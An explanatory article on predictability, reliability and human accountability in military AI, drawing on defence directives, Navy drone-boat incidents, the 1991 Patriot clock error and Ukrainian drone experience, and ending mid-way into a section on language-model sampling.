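# Predictability, reliability and human accountability in military AI

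## What predictability, reliability and accountability mean for military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise takes human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, ranking possible targets or summarising a week of reports. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025), a study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes uses in command, intelligence, drones, logistics, training and office work. Armed forces want such software to do what its users expect, and they want a person to answer for the result when it does not.

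A hypothetical case shows how the two demands are connected. A platoon keeps a truck-mounted gun beside its trench to shoot down small drones. On the practice range, the targets always came from the front, and the gun turned a few degrees and fired. On the platoon's third night in position, the gun swings through half a circle, its barrel passing just above four soldiers digging beside the truck, and stops on a quadcopter returning to the platoon's own pilot. The gun does not fire, but the sergeant cuts the power. The next morning, the manufacturer's technician explains that nothing went wrong. The gun is designed to follow every small flying object in any direction and hold its fire when the object transmits a friendly code. The soldiers had not known this, and they keep the gun off for the rest of the week.

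### Reliability, robustness and controllability

The gun had worked by its maker's standard, and official definitions would probably support the maker. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House's June order on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Under this definition, a system can be called reliable only after someone has written down what it is required to do. The claim also covers only the given conditions, so finding 99 of every 100 trucks in summer daylight doesn't show that a camera is reliable in snow.

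Robustness, in the same list of definitions, is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. For the gun, this means still being able to tell a friendly quadcopter from a hostile one in a sandstorm, or while an enemy is jamming the friendly code. The list also includes steerability, which means shaping a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, but it does not include predictability.

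Controllability is the ability to monitor how a system operates and what comes of it, and to "take corrective action as needed". The sergeant had that ability, but only just: the barrel had already crossed four people by the time the power went off. The White House's wording has no time limit in it. The Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its directive on such weapons, does set one for autonomous weapons under human supervision, whose operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". (The Trump administration has since renamed the department the Department of War, and NSPM-11 orders an update of the directive, so the 2023 definitions may change.)

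### Predictability, and two things that resemble it

Reliability is a property of a system in particular conditions. Predictability also depends on the people who use the system, because it is how well they can foresee what the system will do in given conditions. A ten-minute briefing would have made the gun far more predictable to the platoon without any change to its code.

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of autonomous weapons and other military AI, pairs predictability with understandability. A system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Either quality can exist without the other. A gunner who has watched a sight correct for wind many times can predict the corrections without knowing how the sight calculates them, while an engineer who can explain every step of a program's training may be unable to predict how it will interpret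 new photographs. Holland Michel also asks what level of predictability is appropriate in any given instance of use. The answer may differ from one mission to the next, so certifying a system at the factory cannot settle the question. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what predictability means for an intelligent system.

For a long time, engineers needed only the concept of reliability. According to *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, they needed a separate concept of predictability only when machines began to learn and act with growing autonomy, because the older standards no longer sufficed. The essay defines predictability as the anticipated behaviour occurring within the task limits of the design. It treats this as a matter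 of degree that could in theory be expressed as a probability. However, the definition leaves open whether the anticipation that counts is the designers' or someone else's.

If predictability comes in degrees, a rule against unpredictable weapons needs a threshold. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this threshold is hard to set, because real systems lie somewhere between simple mechanisms with little ability to adapt and machines that no armed force would deploy. They would weigh predictability together with other risks, so that a highly unpredictable component with negligible effects might still be acceptable. They also point out that hardware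 limits how unpredictable a weapon's effects can be. For example, people can know a gun's range even if they cannot predict where it will turn next.

Repeatability is a narrower property. A system is repeatable if it gives the same output every time it receives exactly the same input. Suppose a recognition program receives one stored photograph of a grain lorry a thousand times and labels it a missile launcher every time. The program is repeatable, but always wrong. An analyst who knows about the error can foresee it and correct for it, so the program is also predictable on that photograph, but it is not reliable. A mine detector that is required to find 98 of every 100 mines buried in dry soil is reliable in dry soil if it meets that requirement month after month.

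An unreliable system can also be predictable. Suppose a battery holds 200 interceptor missiles, and long experience shows that 5% of them fail. If the requirement allows only 1%, the missiles are unreliable, but the commander can still plan with them. About ten of the 200 will fail, and there is a more than 90% chance that the number will be between 4 and 16. If the commander fires two at each target, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. The failures are predictable only in aggregate, because the commander cannot foresee which missiles will fail.

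That sum is correct only if the missiles fail independently. Failures caused by worn fuzes may be nearly independent, but failures of two missiles that run the same recognition software and look at the same decoy are not. If the first mistakes the decoy for the target, the second very probably will too, and the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 400 back towards 1 in 20.

### Three kinds of system

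The form a failure takes depends on how much stands between the software's output and the use of force. In an autonomous weapon system, nothing has to stand between them. The Department of Defense applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The platoon's gun qualifies even though the sergeant could switch it off, because the department's directive includes weapons with an override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. "Those four tanks on the bridge" is a specific group, but a missile instructed to hit "any tank of that model in the valley" would be selecting its own targets.

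Published definitions of "autonomous weapon" differ, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. Blanchard and colleagues require a machine that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and they count only kinetic force, which works by physical impact or explosion. The directive also covers non-kinetic force. A device that picked out cars at a checkpoint and stopped their engines with microwaves could therefore be an autonomous weapon under the directive but not under Blanchard and colleagues' definition.

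The most important failure in this group is an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. Blanchard and colleagues note that one malfunction can cause several unintended engagements in a row. The department counts human error, faulty interaction between people and machine, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which rules out a weapon that never fires.

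A decision-support system ranks, summarises or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. It can fail by wrongly including a building on a target list or by omitting an enemy rocket battery. The error has no physical effect until an officer acts on the list, perhaps hours later. Press investigations have described systems of this kind that the Israel Defense Forces used to generate targets in Gaza. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) reports that Israel has given little information about how these systems work, and has argued that it does not use AI to select targets autonomously without human involvement. The American directive does not cover software that only advises and is not part of a weapon system.

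General-purpose language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. They can draft an order, summarise intelligence or write code, although nobody built them specifically for any of those tasks. A typical failure is to state something false in fluent prose. For example, a summary of an intercepted message might drop the word "not", or place a battalion in a town it left last week, and sound as confident there as in the correct sentences around the error. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), an expert note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), describes generative AI, the wider class that includes these models, as "immature and brittle", with limitations in correctness, reliability and predictability. According to the note, this may not matter much for some military uses, but care is needed where the output feeds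 weapons or decision support.

The note dates from April 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. But better models do not remove one difficulty, which comes from the definitions. Reliability means performing "as required", and the department's principles for AI call for "explicit, well-defined uses" within which testers can check a capability. A model that will attempt almost any task has no single requirement to meet, so testers can measure its reliability only for specific tasks, such as summarising intercepted messages in a particular language.

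These categories describe roles, and one piece of software may have more than one. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to give commanders information for their decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, reported that American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April without public disclosure, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans initiate those actions at present. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But if a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, a decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon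 only in what that person can notice and do in the time available.

### Who might answer

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome and bear the consequences. Suppose the gun had fired that night and wounded one of the diggers. A private had switched it on at dusk, under orders. The private and the software would both have helped cause the wound, but that alone would not make either accountable. The software cannot answer for anything, and the private may only have followed the drill. People can also be accountable for faults they did not produce themselves. Under Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, software developers remain fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI tools generate for them, as MeriTalk reports in *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

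Legal liability requires a legal rule and a body that applies it. The company commander might lose the post after an inquiry even if no court could convict, and the state might owe compensation even if no individual had committed an offence. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. A lieutenant who took over the platoon that same afternoon would have to answer for the gun, because that duty comes with the post, but few people would blame the lieutenant for a fault there had been no time to find.

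Official texts are less exact. The "Accountability" passage in NSPM-11 makes commanders and heads of agencies answerable for duties concerning free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but it does not deal with a weapon that hits the wrong target. The 2023 directive comes closer to doing so with its principle that personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities", which covers everyone from testers to frontline troops.

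An inquiry would look at a few people. The operator, who runs or supervises the system, is closest to the event but often has the least influence over how the machine behaves. The commander has the authority to order or permit its use, and in this case let soldiers dig within reach of the barrel. An approving official accepted the test results and allowed the weapon into service. Many American autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, though a supervised gun that only shoots down drones may be exempt from their review. The developer, usually a company, knew that the gun could turn all the way around and decided how prominently to mention this in the manual. The state can also admit a wrong and pay compensation. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a continuing debate about both state and individual responsibility,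 in which governments disagree on whether existing law is enough.

The developer knew how the gun turned and the sergeant knew where the platoon was digging, but none of these people knew both. Some writers argue that dividing knowledge in this way leaves a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Persi Paoli and colleagues want states to adopt accountability measures so that AI does not create "a vacuum of responsibility". Marijan asks how much an operator would have to understand for such accountability to be clear, and whether a commander needs to know how each node of an AI system connects to the others. One sentence in a briefing would have been enough for the gun, but it is much less clear what people using a language model would need to be told.

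## Why troops need systems whose behaviour they know

Soldiers spend much of a battle within range of weapons operated by others on their own side. They can avoid the explosions only if someone has planned where and when each weapon will strike, which requires knowing how the weapons behave.

### How a plan uses known behaviour

An infantry company might have to capture a trench, with a large explosive drone due to hit it just before the soldiers arrive. The assaulting platoon leaves a hedge 600 metres away at 06:00 and covers 100 metres a minute. Fragments are dangerous out to 150 metres and the drone lands within 50 metres of its aiming point, so the captain wants everyone at least 200 metres away until it has exploded. The platoon will reach that distance at 06:04. If the drone explodes then, the defenders have two minutes to recover before the infantry reach the trench.

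A drone that always arrives three minutes late does not harm this plan, because the pilot can launch it three minutes early. If the delay instead varies from zero to three minutes, no launch time removes the risk. If the pilot launches early, so that the drone explodes between 06:01 and 06:04, the defenders may get five minutes to recover. If the pilot aims for 06:04, the platoon may have to lie in the open for three minutes, 200 metres from the enemy. And if there is no explosion at all, the drone may have crashed in a field, or it may be lying in the trench that the platoon is about to enter, still able to explode.

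Safe distances grow when a weapon picks its own target. For a drone that flies to a fixed point, the captain adds the reach of the fragments to the aiming error and gets 200 metres. For a drone that searches up to a kilometre around that point and attacks what it finds, the captain has to add that kilometre, which makes 1,200 metres, so the platoon is in danger before it leaves the hedge. A boundary in the software would reduce the distance, provided that it still works when the enemy jams satellite navigation. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and become a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

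Commanders draw fire-control lines on the map between neighbouring units, often along a road or stream that everyone can see. Nobody fires across the line without asking the unit on the other side, which may have just moved people there. An artillery crew respects the line by checking the target's coordinates before it fires. A homing drone that follows a truck over the line crosses without anyone having asked, and the soldiers on the far side have no reason to be under cover.

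Soldiers also use known behaviour to identify their own side's machines. Ukrainian drone operators often warn nearby units before they fly, according to Topky.sk's *Šokujúce priznanie ukrajinských vojakov*, a Slovak account from May 2026 of reporting by Business Insider. Soldiers still sometimes shoot down Ukrainian drones because they cannot tell in time whose they are. Nikita Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said that it may be safer to shoot at anything that looks like a drone and flies within a hundred metres. He counts friendly fire and jamming by Ukraine's own side among the main causes of lost equipment, though the total is unknown. A warning that a drone will cross the wood at ten past four helps only if the drone does so. If its software changes the route, the soldiers under the new route see a drone that nobody warned them about.

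Drills depend on equipment behaving the same way every time. A mortar crew practises loading and ducking until they can do it without thinking, and this is safe because the mortar always fires at the same interval after the bomb drops in. If that interval changed, the drill would become dangerous. In *AI on the Frontline*, a memo on how armed forces adopt AI, Kreps (2025) argues that faster fielding shortens training, so operators rehearse fewer situations. She describes how the developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, delivered updates to units in combat within days. Such updates can fix a fault quickly, but they can also change how the system behaves just after a soldier has learned it.

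Kreps also imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed but use software with different default settings. One team fires as soon as the software recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. As a result, the strike is late, the teams watch the same ground twice and their aircraft waste fuel. The same thing can happen with identical software, because some operators accept a recommendation to save time and others check it even when the software reports high confidence. Kreps does not estimate how common such mismatches are, but she reports that NATO officials have acknowledged that member states use different confidence thresholds. She proposes a shared rule under which units act at once on high-confidence identifications, have a person review medium-confidence ones and collect more information on the rest. This rule would make the teams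 act alike only if a confidence score of 90% meant the same thing in both systems.

### When a machine starts, stops or turns without warning

During the US Navy's 2025 trials of unmanned speedboats off California, people were close to boats that behaved unexpectedly. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account of one incident from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. On 23 June, support boats were towing several of the speedboats out of Channel Islands Harbor. The speedboats' engines were in neutral, and their steering software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea, but on one boat it came on. The software required that boat to keep 80 metres away from every other object, although it was still tied to the towboat.

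The drone sped away, slowed, sped up again and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He had no way to take control of the drone. It then turned back and sped towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain drove his own boat between them, and a third boat pulled the first captain out of the water. All this took about three minutes.

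DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a spokesperson for the Navy command in charge, who said an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had produced it. According to Manson, the safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had sent a message by mistake and released the lock on the autonomous mode. In August 2025, Reuters quoted a person with direct knowledge who blamed both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software. Both accounts may be right, since a single mistaken message should not be able to start a boat under tow.

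L3Harris, the maker of the autonomy software, said that the operator was not its employee and that its product had shown it could control craft from different manufacturers. After the accident, the boats received a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The display matters for people nearby. An engineer who knew about the 80-metre rule might have guessed that a boat in autonomous mode would try to move away from the towboat, but the captain could not have used that knowledge without seeing that the mode was on.

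Stopping can also be dangerous. During another test in July, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. The boats were made by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, and nobody was aboard. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought technology for the tests, then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said that it stood behind the safety of its product.

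Two months earlier, the Navy had tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, a control program from the defence company Anduril. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the Wall Street Journal's account, in which the idle boats became a hazard to other vessels and crews worked through the night, towing them to shore until nine the next morning. Engineers often design machines to stop when their instructions make no sense. This is sensible for a lathe, but a boat that stops at night can block the path of other boats. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration at once. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise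 safely.

An aircraft that turns unexpectedly gives people below little time to react. At an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, an Anduril Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, spun out of control and hit the ground near soldiers. Mid Bay News reported that Anduril blamed a rotor fault and has since repaired it. Army officials said the aircraft had done well overall but needed better power management in extreme cold.

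Anduril wrote "We do fail … a lot" in a long reply to its critics, which Chomsky quotes extensively in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company says that it runs thousands of tests a year, that the press picked out a handful of bad ones, and that large trials are meant to expose such faults. It also says that before testing resumed it fixed the fault that had left the boats idle, and that 13 Army units flew Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year.

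Much of this is fair, since a trial that never produced a failure would teach engineers little. But neither side has published the figures a planner would need. When two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in 2025, the company called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and cited more than 2,000 hours of flying. It did not give the results of those flights, and Reuters could not establish how many had failed. Planners can therefore learn from the reported cases how unexpected behaviour endangers people nearby, but not how often it happens.

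### Dhahran, 1991: a fault that repeated exactly

A system's fault can also be completely regular yet unknown to the people who depend on it. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud, an Iraqi ballistic missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, and no Patriot fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot's software used ordinary arithmetic and no machine learning, and *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, traced the error through the code.

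When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the region of sky where it should appear next, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The radar discarded everything outside the gate, so if the gate was in the wrong place, the system did not track the missile.

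The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, 0.000110011001100..., much as one third is endless in decimals. The computer had room for only 24 bits and cut off the rest, which made its value for a tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too small. The error grew with every tick:

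- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

The radar's range gate was more than half a kilometre from the right place. GAO gives a timing error of 0.3433 seconds and a shift of 687 metres, which implies a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the lower speed GAO mentions elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift would be about 575 metres.

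That calculation leaves something out, as Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, noticed. To track a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If the clock loses the same tiny fraction throughout, the error almost disappears when the computer subtracts one time from the other. Call the fraction *e*, which was about 0.00000095, and the true times of the pulses *t*₁ and *t*₂. Then:

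- both times from the old calculation: (1 − *e*)*t*₂ − (1 − *e*)*t*₁ = (1 − *e*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁)
- a corrected time minus an old one: *t*₂ − (1 − *e*)*t*₁ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *e* × *t*₁

For pulses one second apart, the error in the first line is a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres. In the second line, the error builds up over the whole time since someone last switched the system on, and after 360,000 seconds it reaches 0.34 seconds. Skeel found that the Patriot's software had the second kind of error. Programmers adapting it to fast ballistic missiles had written a more accurate way of converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the about half a dozen places where the program needed it, which made a harmless inaccuracy dangerous.

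The fault was fully repeatable, so any Patriot that ran this software for 100 hours would have put its range gate in the same wrong place, and anyone with the formula could have predicted the shift to within a few metres. The soldiers at Dhahran did not have the formula, although some of the information had reached the Army two weeks earlier. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama learned from Israeli data that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach that limit after 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

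According to GAO, nobody in the project office did that calculation at the time. Officials assumed that no unit would run a Patriot for so long, because the Army had designed it to move around Europe and stay in one place for only a few hours. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock and kept the error small by switching the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. They could not have known this from the warning, because it did not say how long was too long.

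American commanders' distrust of the Patriot made things worse. They had portable recorders that could have shown how their Patriots were performing, but left them disconnected because they feared a recorder might unexpectedly shut the system down. The Israelis connected theirs and found the shift.

Even with a corrected clock, the Patriot battery might not have saved the barracks. In *Operation Desert Storm* (April 1992), GAO told Congress that the evidence did not support the project manager's claim that the Patriot had succeeded against 70% of Scuds. The clock error left the battery no chance of intercepting the Scud that hit the barracks, but nobody can say how good its chance would have been without the error. A Patriot could also fail by hitting the wrong target, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft.

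### What Ukrainian units report

In Ukraine, drones are unreliable in large part because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and aircraft. Many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock. A person selects a target on the screen, and the drone's camera and software keep steering towards it if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, called this "quite useful" in comments to Business Insider, reported in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg (*Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*). Operators often lose the signal just before impact, and not only because of jamming. The Hornet, which communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose its connection in a steep dive.

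The improvement appears to be large. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that autonomous guidance in the last stretch of the flight raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* from April 2026. One or two drones are then often enough where eight or nine would otherwise be needed. A planner who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit needs 15 drones at a hit rate of 15%, because the chance that all 15 miss is 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. At a hit rate of 75%, two drones are enough, because the chance that both miss is 0.25², or about 6%. These calculations assume that the drones miss independently of one another.

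CSIS based its figures on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high hit rates. The figures also don't cover where the 20 to 30% of drones that miss end up. It is still plausible that the software raises the hit rate, and its task is small. A person has already chosen the target, and the drone only continues the pilot's attack after the link drops. CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself.

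Other units have dealt with jamming by keeping the pilot connected. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. The cable lets a person keep steering until the end, but it does not improve the drone's own judgement. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

Some systems that did well elsewhere disappointed Ukrainian troops. Soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that Anduril's Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and the Ukrainians stopped using them in 2024. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* gives this account, based on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Anduril replied that such difficulties are normal in weapons development and do not point to a basic flaw. Its statement, quoted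 by Chomsky, concedes that Altius and Ghost both struggled early in the war, when electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15%. Anduril says that its engineers then worked alongside Ukrainian units and substantially redesigned Ghost, and that the new version, Ghost X, later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in American jamming tests.

The company defends its approach by quoting the view that "an 85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. For some uses this is clearly right. A unit can send more drones if 15 of every 100 lose their way and fall harmlessly into a field, but it will probably stop using them if the same 15 turn round and look for a target among the people who launched them. Troops therefore need to know how a drone fails as well as how often.

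### How much sameness is useful

The captain planning the attack on the trench needed the drone to arrive within a certain time and stay within a certain area. Two drones could take quite different paths within those limits without disrupting the plan. Armed forces already accept this kind of variation in people. No two soldiers cross a field at the same speed, and some operators check what others accept. Their comrades cope partly because they have trained together for months, and partly because a confused person usually shows it and can answer a question, whereas the captain of the towboat could not ask the drone anything.

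Variation can even be an advantage. Two groups of 100 attack drones might have the same average failure rate. In the first, each drone has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. In the second, all 100 run software with the same fault, which makes them all fail under a condition that occurs in 5% of attacks, perhaps a low sun on wet ground.

| In one attack by 100 drones | Independent failures | One shared fault |
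|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 fail | 1.1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 5% |

A commander who needs at least 90 of 100 drones to work should prefer independent failures to a shared fault, because the attack falls short about once in 90 times instead of once in 20. The shared fault is better if the plan collapses when a single drone fails, since it leaves all 100 working 95% of the time. Most plans have some slack, so independence usually helps. Over a campaign of 20 attacks, the shared fault has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of disabling every drone in at least one attack.

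Real fleets lie somewhere between the two columns. If *n* drones each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two failures is *r*, the variance of the number of failures is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]. For the 100 drones, the standard deviation is about 2.2 failures with no correlation, 7.2 with a correlation of 0.1, and 21.8 with a completely shared fault (*r* = 1). Even a modest common weakness therefore makes the number of losses much harder to predict. The Lattice boats came close to the second column, with more than a dozen idling in a single exercise.

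Soldiers share faults as well. They may have learned the same wrong recognition drill or received the same false report, and panic spreads among them. But they differ somewhat in what they notice and what they have experienced, while copies of a program all run exactly the same code. Shared code is easier to fix, though. Once engineers had found the Patriot's clock error, one new version of the software could correct every battery, whereas a hundred badly trained soldiers would each need retraining.

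An enemy can make the shared fault far worse. The 5% in the table applies only if the triggering condition occurs by chance. If the enemy discovers that a certain pattern of wet tarpaulin confuses the software, it can put tarpaulins on every vehicle, and the failure rate in those attacks then approaches 100%. The enemy can also learn from regular behaviour that is not a fault, such as a drone always approaching along the same valley. A commander therefore wants the drone to be predictable only to friendly troops. One way to achieve this is to vary the route at random within a corridor and a period that all friendly units know. Soldiers on the ground then know where no drone will fly, so they do not need to know the exact path.

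Buying from several makers reduces the risk that all the systems will fail in the same way, but it gives troops more kinds of behaviour to learn. It also creates new interfaces between programs written on different assumptions, and Anduril says these interfaces cause problems in large trials.

### Pfaff's case for fit

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can tell when a system has failed. That is easy when a drone misses a truck. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues that it is not easy for much of what armed forces now want from AI. He focuses on software that helps commanders and their staffs plan.

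Pfaff accepts reliability as the standard for programs that classify objects or describe current conditions. If a program labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle go and look, and engineers can retrain the program if it was wrong. No one can check a plan or a forecast of enemy intentions this way when the commander has to decide. The outcome may not show whether it was sound either, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence. Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have none.

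He also worries that a very reliable machine makes its users less attentive, and that this danger would grow as the software improved. He therefore concludes that commanders should judge the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures, much as they already judge a combat unit by how its parts work together. He calls the standard "cognitive fit" and divides it into three parts. Representational fit is whether the arrangement picks up the relevant facts and presents them clearly. Inferential fit is whether it produces plausible explanations that people can act on. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether feedback improves the next round. Staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift. Pfaff says a good arrangement need not always be right, and compares it to a predator that catches enough prey to survive.

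The Dhahran failure partly supports his view. The clock error became dangerous because a crew ran the system far longer than its designers expected, and the people who knew about the error sent a warning that didn't say how many hours were too many. Someone who examined the software only under its intended conditions, a few hours in one place, might have approved it. An assessment of how crews actually used the Patriot in Saudi Arabia would have been more likely to catch the problem.

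But his standard is hard to apply. Pfaff concedes that the quality of decisions, unlike their speed, is not easy to measure, and all three kinds of fit have the same problem. A testing office can reject a recognition program that finds 80 trucks in 100 when the contract requires 95, but it would struggle to reject a planning tool for insufficient inferential fit, and a supplier could always claim that the staff needed more time to adapt.

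His argument about outcomes also works against his remedy. If a plan's success or failure is such weak evidence of its quality, a staff will have trouble learning from outcomes whether its fit is improving. Pfaff could answer that a pattern emerges over many cycles, but that brings reliability back in, because a staff can score many forecasts taken together. If a program gives a 70% chance of an enemy crossing on 100 occasions, there should be about 70 crossings. Staffs can do this for forecasts they make every day, such as where enemy supply trucks will be tomorrow, but not for a decision that comes up once in a war, where Pfaff's doubts about reliability are strongest.

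A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American agency that analyses satellite images, took nearly the opposite position some months earlier. His Cipher Brief opinion piece, *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, calls for officials to score each model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and approve it for that use alone. He holds that accuracy and safety go together and that "good enough" is a liability. His proposal suits models with a narrow task, and Pfaff would probably agree with it there. It helps less with open-ended requests, such as a request for three possible courses of action.

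The predator comparison is the weakest part of Pfaff's case. A predator that misses its prey goes hungry itself, but the harm from a bad military recommendation often falls on people who had no part in the decision, including soldiers sent towards the wrong trench. They would want to know how often the software is wrong about facts that can be checked, such as where the trench is. People can adapt to a machine's errors only if those errors stay roughly the same from week to week, so good fit itself depends on known behaviour. At Dhahran, an ordinary endurance test would have exposed the fault before anyone had to adapt to it, and the Army ran one after the attack.

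## What makes an AI system behave differently from one run to the next

Many AI systems are less consistent than the old Patriot software, which always put the range gate in the same wrong place after running for 100 hours. A staff officer who asks a language model the same question twice, five minutes apart, about when to move a supply column may get the answer "tonight" the first time and "wait for the bridge" the second. The cause is sometimes a random draw inside the program or other people's use of the same server, and sometimes a change in the input or the world.

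### Random sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. That token then becomes part of the input for the next step. Two runs can therefore start from the same question, draw different tokens early on and produce very different answers. If one run produces the word "withdraw", for example, the sentences that follow will probably explain how to withdraw.

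Temperature, a setting that users can often change, controls how much the draw favours the leading token. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose "hold" has a score of 2, "withdraw" has a score of 1, and no other token has a real chance:

| Temperature | Chance of "hold" | Chance of "withdraw" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
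| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score. Users often prefer a higher setting, because a staff that wants three different courses of action needs some variety. Asking several times and taking the most common reply also gives a steadier answer, but neither method improves the quality of the model's most common answer. If a model gives the same answer 84% of the time, that answer will be the majority in five independent runs about 97% of the time, using five times as much computation.

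### Rounding and server load

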